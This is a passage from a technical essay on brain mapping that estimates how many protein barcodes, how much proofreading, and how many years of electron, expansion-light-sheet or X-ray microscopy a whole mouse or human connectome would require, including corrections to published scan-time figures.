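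The imaging figure is also uncertain, because each round of staining needs another scan. If Payne's tenfold saving refers to a single scan, the pilot's 12 rounds would more than cancel it. Tracing every cell would also need a larger expansion, and a 16-fold gel has about 33 times as much volume to scan as a 5-fold one. Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress them as they came off the microscope.

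E11 Bio plans to address the pilot's limits by combining barcodes with a dense stain like the one used in LICONN. The barcodes would resolve cases where shape alone was ambiguous. Payne's roadmap included sample images of mouse hippocampus with both. But Park and colleagues described the combination as future work in September 2025, and E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* still lists their preprint as the paper on the method.

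The roadmap called for ten times more volume and ten times more barcodes each year. At that rate, the volume would grow from the pilot's 0.01 mm³ in December 2024 to about 1 mm³ by the end of 2026 and a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. E11 Bio has not published a volume close to 1 mm³, but it may be working on one. Its *Careers* advertises for a scientist to manage "petabytes of imaging data", whereas the pilot's 23 sets of images would take about 2 terabytes at one byte per voxel.

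### How many tags a whole brain needs

Payne and colleagues estimate that PRISM produced about 100,000 different barcodes. That number comes from a simulation of a million labelled cells, so at least 90% of those cells would have shared a barcode with another cell. In the same simulations, about 5,000 cells could be labelled before half of them shared a barcode.

More tags would help, and a simple model shows how many. Suppose each tag appears in 20% of neurons, independently of the others. Two neurons agree on a tag if both have it or both lack it:

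0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

With n tags, the chance that two neurons have identical barcodes is 0.68ⁿ. In a brain of N neurons, at least 99% will be unique if each has, on average, no more than 0.01 matches:

N × 0.68ⁿ ≤ 0.01

By this calculation, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 78 tags. If each tag appeared in half the neurons, the chance that two neurons match on a given tag would fall from 0.68 to 0.5, and 43 tags would be enough.

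| Neurons to tell apart | Tags needed if each is in 20% of neurons | Tags needed if each is in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 near a gap | 30 | 17 |
| 70 million (mouse brain) | 59 | 33 |
| 86 billion (human brain) | 78 | 43 |

Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. In this model, about 94% of neurons would have a unique barcode if each tag reached half the neurons, but only about one in seven would if each tag reached 20%. Reaching half would be a big change from the pilot, in which the average labelled cell had four tags. With a set of 43 tags, the average cell would need about 21.

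The model also predicts more unique tag combinations than the pilot found in real tissue. In the pilot, each tag appeared in 22% of the labelled cells on average. Independent tags at that rate would have given at least 92% of the 146 cells a unique combination, but the team found that only 80% had one. Some neurons were infected by many viruses and others by only one, and cells with a single tag accounted for 70% of the matches. However, the model treats each tag as either present or absent. Software can also compare brightness, which may distinguish two neurons that have the same tags in different amounts.

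Extra tags also take time. PRISM stains up to six targets per round and uses one of them for alignment, so 78 tags would take at least 16 rounds. In the pilot, each round needed two overnight antibody treatments, followed by five to six hours of stripping.

A barcode can still be useful without being unique in the whole brain. If shape has already narrowed the choice to 1,000 fibres near a gap, the barcode only has to identify the right one, and 30 tags would usually be enough even at 20%. Park and colleagues found few clashes within small regions of the pilot. When they simulated wider gaps, matching became less reliable as the gap grew, but using more tags improved it. They could reconnect some neurons across hundreds of micrometres, far wider than the gap left by a few lost slices.

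### Barcoding a human brain

Nobody can add these barcodes to a brain that is already in storage, because only living cells can make them. The viruses deliver genes, and neurons then need time to produce the proteins and spread them along their axons.

A person who wanted their brain scanned would therefore need the treatment weeks before death, so someone who died unexpectedly could not have it. The treatment would have to reach nearly all 86 billion neurons, and each would have to take up many different viruses without harm. In the pilot, an injection directly into the hippocampus labelled only about half the cells in the imaged volume. If the treatment altered how neurons behave, it would also defeat part of the purpose of the scan.

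Natural barcodes, such as the protocadherins that McKenzie and colleagues stained in donated brains, would avoid this, but nobody can yet read them in expanded tissue. Barcoded mice could also help human scanning indirectly, by showing which fragments belong to the same neuron. Researchers could use those examples to train software to trace neurons in tissue without barcodes. Human neurons differ from mouse neurons, so the software would still need testing on human tissue.

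### Better tracing without barcodes

Software that traces neurons by shape has none of these problems, and it also works on electron microscope images. In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, which joins the fragments left by segmentation. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. For each possible join, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron, based on its branches, curves and proportions. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

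If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's cost estimate would fall from $7–21 billion to $90–260 million. Another of his figures, a PATHFINDER proofreading speed of 67,200 µm³ per hour, gives a smaller saving. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. That is 1/27 of Wellcome's estimate and would cost roughly $260–780 million at the same pay rates.

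Either result would remove most of the cost that barcodes are meant to reduce, but nobody has yet used PATHFINDER to proofread a whole mouse brain. Shape-based software has also done well on expanded tissue, including in the LICONN tests. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping.

Barcodes still have one clear advantage where tissue is missing. The shapes on either side of the gap may fit together in several ways, and a barcode provides evidence that the images don't contain. Park and colleagues therefore propose using both approaches together. For a mouse, that may be the cheapest way to deal with damaged samples. For a human donor, only shape-based tracing is available now, and its error rate would have to fall much further. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so proofreading a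 human brain would take more than 4 million person-years, even at PATHFINDER's speed and if human neurons were no harder to trace.

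## How long it would take to scan a human brain

A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of 10 nm. An electron microscope that recorded 100 million of them every second, day and night, would need about 380,000 years:

1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ 10⁸ voxels per second = 1.2 × 10¹³ seconds

At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would need 190,000 years, or 190,000 machine-years if many microscopes shared the work. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Gregory Jefferis and others, estimate that about 30,000 electron microscopes could scan a human brain in a decade. That is about 300,000 machine-years, which falls within this range.

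To meet that schedule, each microscope would have to image about 0.33 mm³ a month. Only Princeton's beam-steering microscopes come close, at a projected 0.3 mm³ a month if they run without interruption. The microscopes that imaged the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex averaged 0.028 mm³ a month, according to Collins and colleagues. At that rate, one microscope would take about 3.6 million years to image a human brain. The Princeton microscopes cost about $500,000 each, so 30,000 of them would cost $15 billion, not counting buildings, staff and repairs.

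### What $100 million of microscopes could do

Collins and colleagues estimated how long electron and expansion microscopy would each take to image a human brain with $100 million of microscopes. They calculated how many microscopes of each type that money would buy at published prices, then how long those machines would take at their published speeds. For expansion microscopy, they first multiplied the brain's volume by the cube of the expansion factor. They assumed that the tissue was undamaged and evenly stained, that it expanded with little distortion, and that the labels were bright enough to image at the published speed.

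The three light-sheet entries in the table are hypothetical. Each combines the speed of a real microscope's scan with an expansion factor that the microscope's developers did not use in that scan.

| Microscope | Price each | Number for $100 million | Voxel in original tissue (nm) | Years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, as used for mouse cortex | $250,000 | 400 | 4 × 4 × 40 | 9,000 |
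| Scanning, 61 beams | $4 million | 25 | 4 × 4 × 33 | 42,000 |
| Transmission with beam steering | $500,000 | 200 | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 1,667 |
| Axially swept light-sheet, 24-fold expansion | $120,000 | 833 | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 654 |
| Faster axially swept light-sheet, 24-fold expansion | $104,000 | 962 | 17.7 × 17.7 × 17.7 | 388 |
| Lattice light-sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | $300,000 | 333 | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 34 |

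On these figures, the best expansion method is 49 times faster than the best electron microscope for the same money. One of the paper's three authors, Todd Huffman, is affiliated with E11 Bio, which is developing expansion microscopy.

The 1,667-year estimate is too low because Collins and colleagues used a rate of 0.3 mm³ a month for each microscope. The Princeton group's projection, which allows for stoppages, is 0.2 mm³. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take about 2,400 years. The 388-year estimate is too high because the calculation used 3.6 mm for one side of a test sample that measured 4.6 mm. The correct result is about 300 years.

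### Why 34 years is too short

The 34-year figure comes from the 10-day scan of a mouse's olfactory bulb, which Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Nanoscale volumetric fluorescence imaging via photochemical sectioning*. A lattice light-sheet microscope captures fine detail quickly, but its lens can focus only a short way into a gel. Wang's team therefore dissolved most of each layer with a thin sheet of laser light after imaging it. Each round of images overlapped the next, so no tissue was missed.

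The scan used about 2-fold expansion and took 142 hours of imaging and 20 hours of dissolving. Collins and his co-authors assumed the same speed but 4.5-fold expansion. They divided the reported voxel size of 56 × 56 × 135 nm by 4.5, which gave voxels small enough for tracing.

However, Wang and colleagues had already divided by the expansion factor, so their 56 nm refers to the original tissue and corresponds to about 108 nm in the gel. The microscope's speed confirms this. It recorded just under 2 trillion voxels an hour at its peak, so it could have recorded at most 284 trillion in 142 hours. Imaging the sample with voxels measuring 56 nm in the gel would have taken more than 600 trillion. At 4.5-fold expansion, the voxels would therefore measure about 24 × 24 × 58 nm and have more than four times the volume of the largest flat voxels that Collins's group accepts.

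Wang's team also tested a setup close to the proposed one on a piece of human hippocampus expanded 4.4-fold. They could follow axons as thin as about 150 nm, which is three times the width of the thinnest axons. They had stained only axons and their myelin sheaths, so their task was easier than tracing every cell.

At 4.5-fold expansion, smaller voxels alone would not separate neighbouring 50 nm axons, because light would still blur the image. Lattice light-sheet microscopes have resolved about 60 nm sideways and 90 nm in depth in tissue expanded 4-fold, which would correspond to about 53 and 80 nm at 4.5-fold. The next table shows how more expansion would sharpen the image and lengthen the scan if the 333 microscopes covered the gel at the same speed.

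| Expansion factor | Voxel in original tissue (nm) | Resolution, sideways and in depth (nm) | Years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 24 × 24 × 58 | 53 and 80 | 34 |
| 8.3 | 13 × 13 × 31 | 29 and 43 | 210 |
| 12 | 9 × 9 × 22 | 20 and 30 | 650 |
| 16 | 7 × 7 × 16 | 15 and 22 | 1,500 |

The smallest expansion factor that meets the voxel limit is 8.3. LICONN, the expansion method that has succeeded at dense reconstruction, has a sideways resolution of 20 nm. Matching that would take 12-fold expansion and about 650 years of scanning. LICONN itself uses 16-fold expansion, at which the scan would take 1,500 years, not much less than the 2,400 years for electron microscopy.

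Different optics could recover much of this loss. At 16-fold expansion, the voxels would be smaller than tracing requires, so the microscope could use a lower-magnification lens that captures a wider patch of gel in each frame. Voxels of 13 × 13 × 46 nm would cut the data about tenfold. If the camera still recorded as many voxels per second, the scan would take about 150 years. The axially swept microscopes in the first table use this approach, with 24-fold expansion and voxels of 425 nm in the gel. But greater expansion dims the labels, so longer exposures could cancel some of the gain.

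With these corrections, $100 million of light-sheet microscopes would take between 150 and 1,500 years to scan a human brain. Finishing in a decade would require $1.5 billion to $15 billion of them, compared with $24 billion for electron microscopes at the Princeton group's projected pace. Expansion microscopy would still require less spending on microscopes, but by a factor of about 1.6 to 16 instead of 49.

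### Speeds reached so far

No one has yet combined light-sheet speed with dense reconstruction of brain tissue. LICONN used a slower confocal microscope. At the speed it averaged over 6.5 hours, one such microscope would need about 940,000 years to scan a human brain. The 61-beam electron microscope would need about 1.05 million years at the speed it maintained for 326 days.

The two microscopes imaged tissue at similar speeds. Tavakoli and colleagues report that their light microscope recorded 17 million voxels per second, each covering about 4.5 times as much tissue as an electron microscope voxel. The electron microscope recorded about 70 million voxels per second, calculated from the volume it imaged and the time it took. Light-sheet microscopes could be much faster, since Wang's reached a peak of more than 500 million voxels per second.

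E11 Bio (2024) expects a tenfold saving on imaging, a smaller advantage than Collins's group claims. Applying that saving to the corrected electron microscopy figure would give 240 years for $100 million, which is within the range above.

### What the imaging time leaves out

For electron microscopy, cutting would be quicker than imaging. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automatic slicers could cut up a human brain in about 11 years. This assumes that a single machine could match both one group's speed of 4,000 slices a day and another group's slice size of 3 mm square. Larger slices may become possible. The New York Times (2025) reported that Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute and his colleagues had found a way to cut microscopically thin sections from an entire mouse brain.

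Expansion microscopy needs far fewer cuts, but Collins and his co-authors say nobody has a proper method for dividing a large brain into blocks, before or after expansion. Wang's group found that blades can tear and distort the gel. Dissolving the gel with light, layer by layer, avoids this problem but left small distortions where the layers met. Because this destroys each layer, researchers would have to finish every round of staining and imaging on a layer before dissolving it.

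Each round of staining requires its own scan. Labeling 20 proteins and imaging five at a time would therefore take four scans, which would increase the imaging time from 210 years to 840.

The images would also be expensive to store. With 18 nm voxels and one byte per voxel, a human brain would produce about 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), or about 650 gigabytes every second if the scan took a decade. Collins and colleagues estimate that the hard disks would cost $2.3 billion, using a 2023 price of $11 per terabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes of data because they assume 10 nm voxels and two bytes per voxel.

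Compression could remove most of this cost. Collins's group cites software that shrank electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making segmentation much worse. At that ratio, 206 exabytes would become 1.6, and the disks would cost about $18 million. The computers would have to compress the images as they arrived, and researchers would need to test whether images of expanded tissue compress equally well.

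Tracing is the largest omission. Zanichelli's group reports that experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they proofread in the human cortex sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. The true figure could be lower, because about 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. It could also be higher, because the cortex sample was only 0.17 mm thick, so the experts were correcting fragments of neurons.

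Collins and his co-authors leave tracing out of their calculations because they expect software to improve alongside the microscopes. They cite RoboEM, a program whose developers estimate that it costs 400 times less than human annotation of similar accuracy. A 400-fold reduction in human work would still leave about 375,000 person-years.

### X-rays as a third route

X-rays can pass through much thicker tissue than electrons can, which avoids most of the cutting. An X-ray microscope records the sample from many angles, and software combines the views into a three-dimensional image. X-rays also have such a short wavelength that the diffraction limit of visible light does not apply. Collins and colleagues recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes a very large investment in a human connectome.

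The fastest X-ray imaging uses synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense beams. Zanichelli and colleagues describe SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about 10 synchrotron facilities that aims to map a human brain in sections 2 to 3 mm thick. It has reached 1 mm³ per minute, a rate that would scan a whole human brain in 2.3 years. Its target resolution of 300 nm is enough to map cells and long-distance fibres but far too coarse for synapses. Another X-ray technique has resolved synapses, but it is too slow for a whole brain.

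Expanding the tissue first could close the gap in resolution. At 16-fold expansion, 300 nm in the gel would correspond to 19 nm in the original tissue. The gel would have 4,096 times the brain's volume, so imaging it at SYNAPSE's current speed would take about 9,300 years. The collaboration's next target is 0.2 mm³ per second, which would reduce the time to about 780 years, or 78 years if ten beams each ran at that speed.

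Expansion X-ray microscopy is at a very early stage. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, reports what he believes is the first X-ray image of cells in expanded tissue. It showed cell bodies but not axons or dendrites, because the stain also stuck to much of the surrounding material. He used a laboratory X-ray microscope and says the method would need changes before it could work at a synchrotron.

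### When a human scan might be feasible

Collins and colleagues think a human connectome by expansion microscopy might be feasible in about 25 to 50 years, though they call this highly uncertain. They expect electron microscopy to take "a very long time". Their forecast depends on further advances in both expansion and light-sheet microscopy, so the error in the 34-year calculation does not rule it out, but the technology must improve more than their table suggests.

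Collman told The New York Times in April 2025 that the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible", although he was optimistic about the mouse. Collins wrote in January 2026 that maps of human and even other primate brains remain distant goals because expansion microscopy is still too slow.

Zanichelli and colleagues give no date for a human connectome, but they say it would require facilities the size of modern semiconductor plants, with thousands of electron or light microscopes or several synchrotron beams. They also think better engineering could make electron microscopes ten times faster or more. A tenfold gain would reduce the 30,000 microscopes to 3,000, at a cost of about $1.5 billion, which matches the lowest light-sheet estimate.

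A mouse connectome would be the first real test of these forecasts. In 2023, Wellcome recommended aiming for one within 10 to 15 years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so equipment that scanned a mouse brain in one year would need 2,400 years to scan a human brain.
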